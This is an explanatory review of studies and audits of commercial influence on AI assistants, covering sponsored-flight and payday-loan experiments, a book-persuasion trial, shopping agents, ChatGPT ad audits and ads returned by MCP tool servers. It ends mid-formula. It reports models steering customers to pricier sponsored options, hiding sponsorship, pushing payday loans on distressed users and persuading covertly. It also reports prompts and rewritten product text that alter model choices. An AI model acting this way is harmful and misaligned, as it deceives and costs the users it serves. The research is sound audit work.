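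## Experiments with assistants told to favour a sponsor

An auditor of a live assistant starts with an answer and has to work out whether a commercial interest changed it. Researchers can avoid that problem by writing the sponsor's instruction themselves and observing how the model and its customers respond. Their results therefore show what is possible rather than what any company does.

### A sponsored flight at twice the price

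Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models play the assistant on a flight-booking site. The operator instructions said that the site had commission deals with a few airlines and suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritise their flights. A customer then asked for a flight on a fixed route and date. The model could see two flights, one from a sponsoring airline and one from a non-sponsor at little more than half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's preference for a particular airline would not distort the results.

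Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and the Chinese model Qwen3 Next in 70%, compared with 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference.

The requests also contained clues to the customer's income, such as an occupation, and the models' recommendations varied with these clues. On average, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to well-off customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. The gap widened when the models reasoned before answering, mainly because they recommended that flight to well-off customers more often.

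To separate concern for the customer from concern for the company, Wu and colleagues also ran a version in which the model knew the customer's wealth and the site's commission rate. They fitted this formula to its choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the formula, α is the model's basic tendency to favour the sponsor, β its sensitivity to the customer's loss, and γ its sensitivity to the company's gain. If the flights cost $600 and $1,300, the price difference divided by wealth is −0.14 for someone with $5,000 but only −0.0035 for someone with $200,000, so a high β lowers the odds of favouring the sponsor far more for the poorer customer. Most models responded to the customer's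 wealth, but they responded less strongly and less consistently to the commission.

A later test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, shows the same pattern without any formula. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. A small payment may therefore steer an answer as much as a large one, so an auditor could not safely ignore small payments.

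In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, the customer had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor and only wanted to book. GPT-5.1's replies still mentioned the sponsored alternative in 88% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast's did in every trial. The replies favoured the sponsor through emphasis and omission, but the researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops. Grok's replies described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one in about 95% of cases. On average, replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time and the sponsorship 65% of the time.

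Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the expensive flight less often than most models, but left out the sponsorship in 98% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored alternative. Grok was among the models that recommended the flight most often, but it left out the sponsorship in just over a third of the comparable replies. A ranking of models by trustworthiness would therefore depend heavily on whether an auditor measured recommendations or disclosure. Wu and colleagues call the omission concealment, although a model can leave something out without trying to hide it.

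The most troubling test involved payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the operator instructions told the model to promote certain payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". That wording gave the models an easy reason to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the lenders in at most 1% of trials, while the other nine models in this test recommended them in at least 60%.

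When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. An auditor who found such an instruction in an assistant's operator prompt would still have to run the assistant to learn the instruction's effect.

### A replication and its three scoring faults

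In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models. Ten were open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, and the other two were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from the original study. The open-weight models recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to well-off customers.

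The payday-loan result also held up. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders to a customer in financial distress in 200 of 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Software counted these cases by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it would also have counted a warning against such loans. Maier and colleagues read 30 random replies and estimated that this overcount was below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, because even finding no errors in them would be consistent with an overcount of nearly 10%. The rates would still be very high after correcting for an overcount that large.

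Before they got these results, Maier and colleagues had rebuilt the test from the published description alone, and some of their first figures were wildly wrong. In both studies, a second language model, called a judge, reads the replies and classifies them. The errors came from how the software passed text to and from this judge:

- The judge had room for only 64 tokens. One judge wrote out hidden reasoning before giving its verdict, used up the space and returned nothing, and the software filed the reply as "unclear". The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% when it should have been about 65%.
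- Some models put their answer in a data field meant for reasoning and left the answer field empty. The software saved a blank reply and never sent it to the judge, so the models seemed to bring up the sponsored flight less often than they did.
- The judge could read a model's private reasoning as well as its answer. The reasoning often repeated the heading "Sponsoring Partners" from the operator instructions, and the judge mistook this for disclosure to the customer. The rate of hidden sponsorship came out at 3%, while the original study had led the researchers to expect about 96%.

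The last fault matters for auditors who have full access to an assistant's records. They have to separate what the customer saw from what only they can see, or they may credit the assistant with a disclosure that no customer received.

Even after the repairs, the rates depended on the judge. For the same 1,000 replies from the open-weight models, GPT-4o counted 47% as sponsored recommendations, while two other judges counted 65% and 71%. Two of the three judges found hidden sponsorship in about a third of the replies, and the other found it in 5%. Both studies use GPT-4o for their main figures, so their agreement doesn't show that its judgments are correct. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

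The two studies also appear to report α on different scales, so the closeness of their values probably means little. Maier and colleagues fitted a formula similar to Wu and colleagues' to GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices and got an α of 0.81, close to the 0.86 that Wu and colleagues had reported. The 0.81 is a log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%. Wu and colleagues' table gives values between 0 and 1 for every model, which suggests that theirs are probabilities.

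A more basic problem is that Maier and colleagues did not measure the no-sponsor baseline, meaning the spread of answers the same system gives with all commercial inputs removed. The sponsored flight was always the more expensive one, so a model that recommended expensive flights to users just because they were rich would also appear to favour sponsors. Without the baseline, the researchers could not determine how much of the 46.9% was due to commercial steering.

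### What customers can do for themselves

Maier and colleagues also tested whether customers could protect themselves by adding a short request to their question. They tried four versions, none longer than thirty tokens:

| Added request | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
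| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

On GPT-4o, the customer's request for a table worked better than any operator-side measure Maier and colleagues tried. An operator instruction to serve only the customer reduced the model's rate from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request reduced it to zero. These results depended little on the judge.

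The table probably accounts for only part of the effect, because the same request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule worked nearly as well on the open-weight models without a table. Price is also an unusually simple criterion. Somebody who wants a quiet and durable dishwasher can't reduce the choice to one number, and a model could still favour a sponsor when filling in the table's columns.

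The request also helps only if the model's options include the better product. In this experiment, the researchers always supplied the cheaper flight. If an assistant's retrieval step had dropped it, the customer would get a table that was neutral in presentation but listed only sponsored flights.

Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask for such tables. They also expect price-comparison services to limit what sponsors can gain. They acknowledge that neither would much help the person in financial distress, who may take the loan as soon as the assistant recommends it. They think the only protection available in that case is to train models to refuse.

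### Two thousand people choosing a book

These tests show what models recommend, but not whether people follow the advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each could browse a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and choose one to receive. Of the books each person saw, the software randomly chose a fifth to be "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, a baseline that the flight tests lacked.

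The researchers compared five ways of shopping for books. One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. A second used a chat assistant that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. A third used an assistant that the researchers had told to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The fourth group used the same persuasive assistant, but received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. The fifth used an assistant told to persuade subtly and conceal that it was doing so.

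| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

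The chat format by itself made little difference, since the first two groups did not differ significantly. The large increase came when the researchers told the model to persuade. Concealment reduced that increase by about 20 points, but the assistant still led about twice as many people to a sponsored book as would be expected by chance.

Each person in the chat groups talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, Grok and Claude were 55 points apart. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues only suggested that the models favour sponsors, while Salvi and colleagues told them to. Models seem to vary in how readily they follow a suggestion, but much less in how well they persuade when an operator instructs them to.

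The models rarely invented facts about the books. They praised the sponsored ones more warmly, related them to the reader's tastes and wrote 67 more words on average about each. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them in flat, unappealing terms. This treatment of the other books predicted people's choices better than the praise did. The researchers can't be sure that it caused those choices, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation. Still, an auditor who read only what an assistant wrote about the sponsor's product could miss an important part of the persuasion.

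### Did people regret their choices?

After choosing, each person could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant had created real interest, because people who had merely given in would have taken the money more often.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive assistant and hardly changed in the search group. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it, though some minded how they had come to choose it.

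These results are limited evidence about harm. The software picked the sponsored books at random, so they were on average as good as the others, and nobody had to pay for them. People steered towards them therefore had little to regret. The flight experiments involve a clearer loss, since the customer pays hundreds of dollars more for a comparable flight, but no real customers took part. An experiment in which people spent their own money on a worse or more expensive product would show whether they remain as satisfied when the advice leaves them worse off.

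The researchers found after the study that they could not deliver the e-book prizes, so they paid people the price of the book instead. This shouldn't have affected the results, because everyone expected to receive a real book when they made their choice.

### Who noticed

Salvi and colleagues asked people whether the assistant had favoured any products and, if so, which ones. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person named that were actually sponsored, with zero for anyone who had noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of people reported bias when the assistant persuaded openly, and 14.6% did when it concealed its intent. Those who reported bias usually named sponsored books.

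Even the group with the warning and the labels scored only 35.1%. Many of them probably did not think of promoting books labelled "Sponsored" as bias, so the score may understate what this group knew.

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied a less forceful kind of promotion. They built a chatbot that worked relevant products into its answers, and 179 people used it for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters. The participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Between two thirds and seven eighths of those who got ads noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions".

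For some participants, each answer that contained an ad also had a "Sponsored" link in the corner. About half of them did not notice the link, and no more than four clicked on it. More of them asked the chatbot about the ads or asked it to stop showing them. People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, though each version of the chatbot had only about thirty users, too few to measure such differences precisely. The chatbot inserted an ad whenever an answer was even remotely relevant to one. Tang and colleagues think rarer ads might annoy people less but be even harder to spot.

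### Labels and fuller disclosure

In the book experiment, sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. With about 400 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a reduction of about 12 points. The two groups also took part about two weeks apart, so differences in who signed up could have affected the comparison. Even a 12-point reduction would have left sponsored choices at more than twice the level expected by chance.

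A label also marks only the sponsored book, not the assistant's discouraging remarks about competing books. The models made these remarks about as often with labels as without them.

Telling people more may work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that was instructed to argue for a particular policy, using facts and evidence, without revealing its goal. People who received no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Those told that the content was AI-generated moved 13.1 points, practically the same, presumably because nearly everybody already knew they were talking to a machine.

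A third group saw the same notice with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much. They also found the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

It isn't clear why this disclosure worked so much better than the warning about sponsored books. Reading that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its purpose may make people warier than the word "Sponsored" does. People may also defend their political opinions more than their choice of a free novel. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing shoppers the sponsor's instructions and testing whether this changes what they choose. If it did, one plain sentence, such as "the shop has told this assistant to recommend its own brand", might help users more than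 a label on each product.

Such a notice helps only if it is true, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that this depends on what the operator reports. They want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Each participant saw the notice in only one conversation, so its effect might also fade as people get used to it.

### Software that shops, and sellers who write for it

Some people will leave the choice entirely to software. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where an AI agent saw eight products, such as staplers or washing machines, and bought one. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and randomly varied prices, ratings, positions and tags to measure how each affected the agent's choice.

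Unlike many of the human shoppers, the agents responded to labels. A "Sponsored" tag reduced a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" tag, which a shop uses to recommend a product, raised the chance to between 19.9% and 42.6%.

Sponsors could still gain overall, because they usually pay for a better position as well as a tag. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row instead of the bottom row multiplied the odds of selection by about 3.4, while the tag reduced them by only about an eighth. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Telling the agents to ignore position did not reduce its effect much.

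The tags also give shops an incentive to sell their endorsements if agents mark down products honestly labelled as advertising and favour those the shop endorses. An agent that reads only the tags couldn't tell a paid endorsement from a sincere one.

Sellers can also influence an agent without paying the shop or the assistant's provider. Allouah and colleagues gave another model a product's description and its competitors' sales figures, and asked it to rewrite the description so that the shopping agent would be more likely to choose the product, without inventing features. In three quarters of cases, the new text made no significant difference. In the rest, the gains were often large, including almost 24 percentage points for a phone cover. On average across all products, rewriting the description raised a product's market share by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent.

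These rewrites stayed within the rules that honest sellers follow. Qiu and Mei cite other experiments in which outsiders steered models by manipulating prompts or the content the models read, but call this evidence "fragmentary feasibility demonstrations".

Allouah and colleagues also found that a model update can change these preferences even when sellers change nothing. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row, but the official release favoured those in the top row. A change in an assistant's recommendations is therefore not by itself evidence that somebody paid for it.

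### What the experiments imply for labels and complaints

The experiments may exaggerate the effects of sponsorship, because people chose low-stakes products in a single session. They may instead understate the effects, because a real advertiser would match products to people rather than pick products at random. None of the sponsorship tests used training to steer a model.

Newer models will not necessarily behave better. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, larger Claude and Gemini models protected the customer more than smaller ones did, but larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models protected the customer less. A result for one company's model may not hold for another company's model or for the same company's next one.

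The experiments give regulators good reason not to rely on labels alone. Labels suit separate ads, where users can see where the promotion begins and ends. When the promotion is part of the assistant's answer, the provider would have to admit to the influence before anyone could label it.

Complaints would be an even weaker safeguard. When the book assistant concealed its persuasion, 14.6% of people reported bias. The published scores imply that roughly 10% to 12% did so in the two groups without active persuasion, and they were not much better than chance at naming the promoted books. A regulator would see almost the same complaint rate for a covertly persuasive assistant as for a neutral-sounding one, although the persuasive assistant led far more people to the sponsor's products.

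A customer who did become suspicious would also have little to report, because they would have only a single conversation. The researchers could identify the steering because they knew the instructions and could compare hundreds of conversations. Many of Tang and colleagues' participants asked the chatbot itself about ads, but an operator that wants to hide a sponsor can also tell the assistant not to mention it.

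## Measurements of assistants in use

Unlike those experimenters, people who study a live assistant have to work from the product's output, which includes the answer, the ads around it and, if they look for it, the material that outside tools pass to the model. The ads are easy to find. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus already carried them in January 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (2026). ChatGPT began carrying them in February.

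### Ninety-one invented users

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa published the main academic study of ChatGPT's ads, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, on 5 August 2026. They used "sock puppets", accounts that pose as ordinary users, so they knew everything each account had done. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on the demographics of real neighbourhoods. They collected 3,602 ads by 191 advertisers from 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations. The ads must date from the first six months of ChatGPT's ad business.

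Ads appeared in fewer than 3% of the conversations. Most were for consumer goods, and retail and information companies accounted for about 57% of them. The ads generally promoted the advertiser rather than a particular product.

Accounts associated with lower incomes got more ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of getting an ad by 0.98. If the effect is equally strong at every income, an account with an income $50,000 higher than another's would have about 36% of the other's odds (0.98^50). For example, if 4% of the lower-income account's conversations had an ad, about 1.5% of the higher-income account's would.

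This pattern held across racial groups. The researchers found no significant difference by race, though their sample was too small to settle the question. They also could not explain the income pattern. Advertisers may have aimed at poorer areas, OpenAI's system may have valued the accounts differently, or the accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, by contrast, well-off customers got more sponsored recommendations. But in that test the model chose what to recommend, while in ChatGPT a separate system chooses the ad.

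The researchers invented the users and chose their questions, so the rate of under 3% may differ greatly from what most people see. The comparison between accounts is more reliable.

Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) present *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* as an analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. They found the ads "clearly separated from the LLM's response text", a finding about layout. Communicate Online mentions no test of whether the answers changed. Such a test would have required a version of ChatGPT with no commercial inputs, which OpenAI does not offer to outsiders.

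### How often ads appear

Marketing companies have published much higher figures. The bigger reason for the difference is that they asked about things to buy, but they also sell services to advertisers and have an interest in making the new market look important.

In June 2026 the analytics company Evertune found ads in about 13% of 400,000 ChatGPT answers, with rates ranging from 6.7% for games to 17.8% for home and garden (*ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*). A few months later it ran almost 4,000 prompts a day for four weeks. Ads appeared in 72% of answers to prompts containing phrases such as "where to buy" or "under $300", but far less often in answers to questions about a product's qualities, such as which car is most comfortable (*Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*).

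SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports a rate between these two, 26%. The company, which sells search-marketing software, ran 50,006 commercial prompts and got ads on 12,974 of them. It had earlier found ads on 29% of commercial queries in Google's AI Mode.

Ad rates for games are easy to misread because some count answers and others count chats. Evertune found ads in 6.7% of answers in June, while *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported them in 47% of chats among US desktop users in September. Advertising was growing quickly, so part of the increase is probably real. But a chat can contain many answers. If each answer has a 6.7% chance of carrying an ad, a chat of nine answers has a 46% chance of containing at least one. The two figures could therefore reflect much the same amount of advertising.

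Advertising rules also change while researchers are taking measurements. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March and had begun to allow some health and finance ads. Measurements from April may therefore reflect rules that no longer apply.

Counts like these can still test some promises, such as those about where ads appear, which outsiders can see. OpenAI says in its help pages that it doesn't run ads near sensitive topics. In SE Ranking's data, as Search Engine Land reports, ads appeared on 28.7% of healthcare prompts, compared with 2.6% in AI Mode. That does not prove a breach, because a commercial healthcare prompt may be about something that isn't sensitive, such as an electric toothbrush. If OpenAI published an exact definition of a sensitive topic, anyone with enough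 accounts could check whether it kept its promise.

### Advertisers inside the answers

SE Ranking also checked whether the ads were related to the answers above them. ChatGPT's answers cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.6% of cases, or roughly 470 of the 12,974 ads, and cited the exact page advertised in 0.09%, or about a dozen ads. They mentioned the advertiser's brand in 4.4% of cases. Google's AI Mode cited the advertiser in 11.5% of cases, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*.

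The numbers can't support Search Engine Land's conclusion that buying an ad doesn't appear to make a brand much more likely to feature in the answer. They leave out how often ChatGPT would have mentioned the same brands without the ads. The 4.4% mention rate would be a large increase if that baseline were 1%, but a decrease if it were 8%.

The comparison is also harder because about 14% of the ads were unrelated to the topic of the prompt, and the share was more than half in each of the News & Politics and Relationships categories. An answer about a divorce is unlikely to mention the meal-kit company advertised below it, so these ads lower the average whether or not payment has any effect. Companies that ChatGPT rarely recommends may also have the strongest reason to buy ads. If so, ChatGPT would recommend advertisers less often than their competitors even without ads, and a modest benefit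 from paying might not show up in the average.

The higher figure for AI Mode has the same weakness. Google may favour its advertisers as sources, or its advertisers may include more large shops whose pages would be useful sources anyway. A company can appear in both the answer and the ad because it is relevant to the query, without either affecting the other.

In Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026), the ad-blocking company eyeo looked at individual ads instead of averages and reported that ChatGPT's answers sometimes recommended a competitor of the brand in the ad below. This is good evidence against steering so strong that ChatGPT always recommends the advertiser, but no evidence against weaker steering. If steering raised an advertiser's chance of being recommended from 20% to 25%, for example, competitors would still get most of the recommendations.

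In eyeo's tests, Copilot's ads were less distinct from its answers than ChatGPT's were. ChatGPT showed a plain box marked "ad", while Copilot wrote a sentence connected to the user's prompt before showing a box marked "sponsored". A reader could mistake that sentence for the end of the answer, particularly if it refers to something they said earlier. Software can easily count the boxes, but an auditor would have to read Copilot's introductions to measure how much they persuade people.

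### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews appear in ordinary search results, so they reach people who haven't chosen to use an assistant. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They took the searches from Google's daily lists of trending queries in 19 categories, including shopping. For each search, their software opened a browser with no history, typed the query one character at a time, and saved the overview, the pages it cited and the other results.

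An overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Google's search ads still appeared on pages with overviews, sometimes above the overview. At least 50.6% of the pages cited in the overviews carried display advertising, and the owners of those pages earn nothing from a reader who stops at the overview. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

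Google could therefore have a commercial interest in showing a summary even if the summary mentions no product. The size of that interest is unclear, because Google also sells display ads on other companies' websites and may lose some of that income when people stop visiting them. An auditor who only checked the wording of summaries for favoured brands would miss this commercial interest.

The study also found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, although Google says that overviews draw on "top web results". Google evidently selects the sources in some other way. That could be harmless because a first page is short and a site ranked just below it would count as absent. The cited sites were also more credible on average than those on the first page. An auditor looking for a commercial preference in the selection would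 need to know which of the sites pay Google or belong to it.

Xu and colleagues broke the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. Most of the unsupported claims were absent from the text that the researchers could retrieve, and the rest contradicted it. An auditor of commercial influence should expect a similar error rate even without a sponsor. One unsupported claim in favor of a product would therefore be weak evidence of influence, but a pattern of unsupported claims that all favored the same manufacturer would be worth investigating.

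All the searches came from one data centre in northern Virginia. Using fresh browsers kept past searches from affecting the results, but it also excluded any ad or source that Google selects because of a person's history. Trending queries are a poor sample of the searches people make when they want to buy something, because those searches often stay the same for years.

### Ads that reach the model first

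The ads described so far go straight to the user's screen. Others reach the model first, through the outside tools it calls. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. A company that offers a tool runs an MCP server, which receives the agent's request and sends back text or data.

On an ordinary web page, the browser displays the word "Sponsored" beside the ad, so the shopper sees both. An MCP server can't show a label to the shopper directly. If an agent asks a shopping server for quiet dishwashers, the server might return a list with "[Sponsored]" in front of the first machine. The agent's software adds the list to the model's context, the text from which the model composes its reply. The model might then recommend the first machine and repeat the label, recommend it without the label, or leave the machine out.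 The shopper sees only the reply, and so may never learn that somebody paid for the ad, even though the server labeled it.

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, measured how common such ads are. They collected server addresses from software registries, security certificates, directories and other public traces, then contacted 332,130 addresses on 12 November 2026. Of these, 101,363 responded without requiring a login. They called only tools that seemed safe, such as read-only searches, and got usable results from 79,892 servers. Software flagged possible ads, and language models checked the flagged servers, or samples of them, against a written definition.

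They found evidence of advertising on 579 of the open servers (0.57%), including servers that only mention ads or commissions in their descriptions. They received ads from 226 servers, and estimate from their samples that about 500 would have returned them. Among 122,656 MCP programs that people can download and run themselves, only 52 served ads.

These percentages are shares of servers, and some servers are used far more than others. One popular shopping server with ads could affect more people than thousands of little-used servers without them. The researchers also could not inspect the 159,724 servers that required a login, which may well include many commercial ones. The low percentage shows that advertising is not yet a normal feature of open MCP servers, but it does not measure how often an agent's user encounters ads.

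Pouryousef and colleagues checked 6,499 ads for five kinds of information that European law or US guidance expects:

| Information sent with the ad | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| Commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Separation from ordinary results | 6.5% |
| Reason for choosing this ad | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

For nine ads in ten, the model received no explicit label to pass on. The study ended at the server's response, so it does not show whether models pass on the labels they do receive. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, the models usually did not mention the sponsorship, but their instructions favoured the sponsors. An agent without such instructions might disclose it more often. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest replaying the collected responses through real assistants to measure how often the label appears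 in the answer.

In 64.9% of cases, the link's address also did not reveal where it led, usually because it first went through a redirect on the server's own website. The researchers classified the links from their text alone and clicked on none, to avoid charging advertisers for visits by a machine, so they do not know where the hidden links led. EasyList, which many ad blockers use, recognised only 4.5% of the ad links, and blocking the rest by website would often have blocked the server's or shop's normal content too.

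Pouryousef and colleagues identified 173 advertising networks that target AI agents, but the companies running the servers had inserted 54.4% of the ads. Networks and other outside sources accounted for 4%, and the origin of the remaining 41.7% was unknown. A server's own ads leave the clearest traces, so some of the unknown ones may come from networks. Even if all of them did, a labelling rule that applied only to advertising networks would miss more than half of the ads. The researchers therefore want the protocol to carry a standard note with each paid item.

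Most of the ads that servers inserted themselves were affiliate links, which pay a commission. Such a link doesn't prove that a recommendation is biased, because a server could rank dishwashers on merit and then attach its affiliate code to every one. Paid placement, by contrast, changes what the model has to choose from, because the server adds items for money. The researchers could confirm paid placement on only nine servers.

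They also tested whether the ads depended on the request. They sent pairs of topics to 171 tools, with each topic in a plain version and in a version with a different purpose, such as "buy [product] online". They repeated the queries in five rounds, 15 minutes apart. To compare two responses, they divided the number of ads that appeared in both by the number that appeared in at least one, so identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0.

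Repeating a query gave almost the same ads, with an average similarity score of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered the score by 0.42, and changing only the purpose lowered it by 0.40. An auditor who tried only one query per tool would therefore miss many of the ads. These differences don't prove that anyone targeted the user, because a shopping server returns different products for different searches, and if every product carries an affiliate code, the ads change too. The disclosures did not change with the purpose of the query, so a tool that left its ads unlabelled for a general question also did so when somebody wanted to buy.

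### Separate ads and the promise about answers

Strong evidence indicates that ChatGPT's standard ads were separate ad units during the period studied. The academic audit found them clearly separated from the answers, and every ad in SE Ranking's much larger sample appeared below the generated text. Adblock Plus, eyeo's browser extension, blocked about 25 million ads on ChatGPT between 30 April and 17 August 2026. It could do so because the ads were distinct objects on the page; a blocker cannot remove favourable wording from within an answer. This evidence mostly predates the sponsored agents and image ads that OpenAI announced in the autumn.

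Layout checks cannot test OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers. If the product search behind ChatGPT gave advertisers a small advantage, the ad would still appear in its box below the answer with the same label, and every check would give the same result as if advertising had no effect on answers. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can't see the ads shown to a user unless the user chooses to ask about one. If that is true, it prevents the displayed ad from affecting the answer in other cases, but it does not rule out advertising influence through retrieval or training.

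Comparing answers from before and after ads arrived doesn't establish whether the ads changed them. The marketing agency Seer Interactive looked back at 206,412 ChatGPT responses about 43 brands and found that the brands' visibility began to shift on 1 December 2025, 46 days before OpenAI announced its ads. The agency links the two events, but a model update or a change to ChatGPT's search that month could have had the same effect.

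Users' impressions are even less reliable. Schneier on Security described "rampant speculation" in January 2026 among people who believed they were seeing paid placements in ChatGPT's responses, some weeks before OpenAI began testing ads. Their suspicions didn't prove that anyone had paid, and they may have mistaken ordinary recommendations for advertising. Commercial influence was still possible without an ad business, however, because manufacturers were already writing web pages aimed at AI models.

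The promise is also narrower than users may think, because it covers only the ads that OpenAI sells. If an assistant calls a shopping server that has added its own paid items, those items become part of the material for the answer, and the assistant's provider may not know that anyone paid for them.

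## What can be inferred from answers alone

Layout checks can't test whether ads influence answers, so auditors have to study the answers themselves. Outsiders can collect thousands of answers, but how much they can infer depends mostly on what they can compare those answers with.

### A difference between two probabilities

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence with a short formula:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

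In this example, x is a dishwasher whose maker pays the assistant's provider, and P is the probability that the assistant recommends it. The vertical bar means "given". The letter u represents the user's preferences, such as wanting a quiet machine, and c is the context, including the question and the earlier conversation. The commercial intervention is π, for instance a bonus for the paying maker in the product search. The symbol ∅ means no intervention, so the second half of the formula is the no-sponsor baseline.

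The word "do", a term from causal statistics, means that somebody sets the condition on purpose and leaves everything else unchanged. Without that control, an auditor might just compare conversations with the bonus to conversations without it. If the provider applied the bonus mainly when people asked for quiet machines, and this machine was quiet, the auditor would mistake a good match for influence.

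Suppose the assistant recommends the dishwasher in 25% of answers with the bonus and in 20% without it. The bonus then raises the system's recommendation rate by five percentage points, but this figure doesn't show which answers it changed. If the bonus never stops the assistant from recommending the dishwasher, four in five of the answers that recommend it would have done so without the bonus, and the other fifth may read exactly like them.

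### What evidence each level needs

Qiu and Mei describe four levels of influence, each requiring stronger evidence to detect than the last. To detect a product mention, an auditor can count how often the dishwasher's name appears in answers with and without the sponsor.

Framing works through an intermediate step, which Qiu and Mei write as a sum over the possible framings X:

P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) × P(X | u, c)

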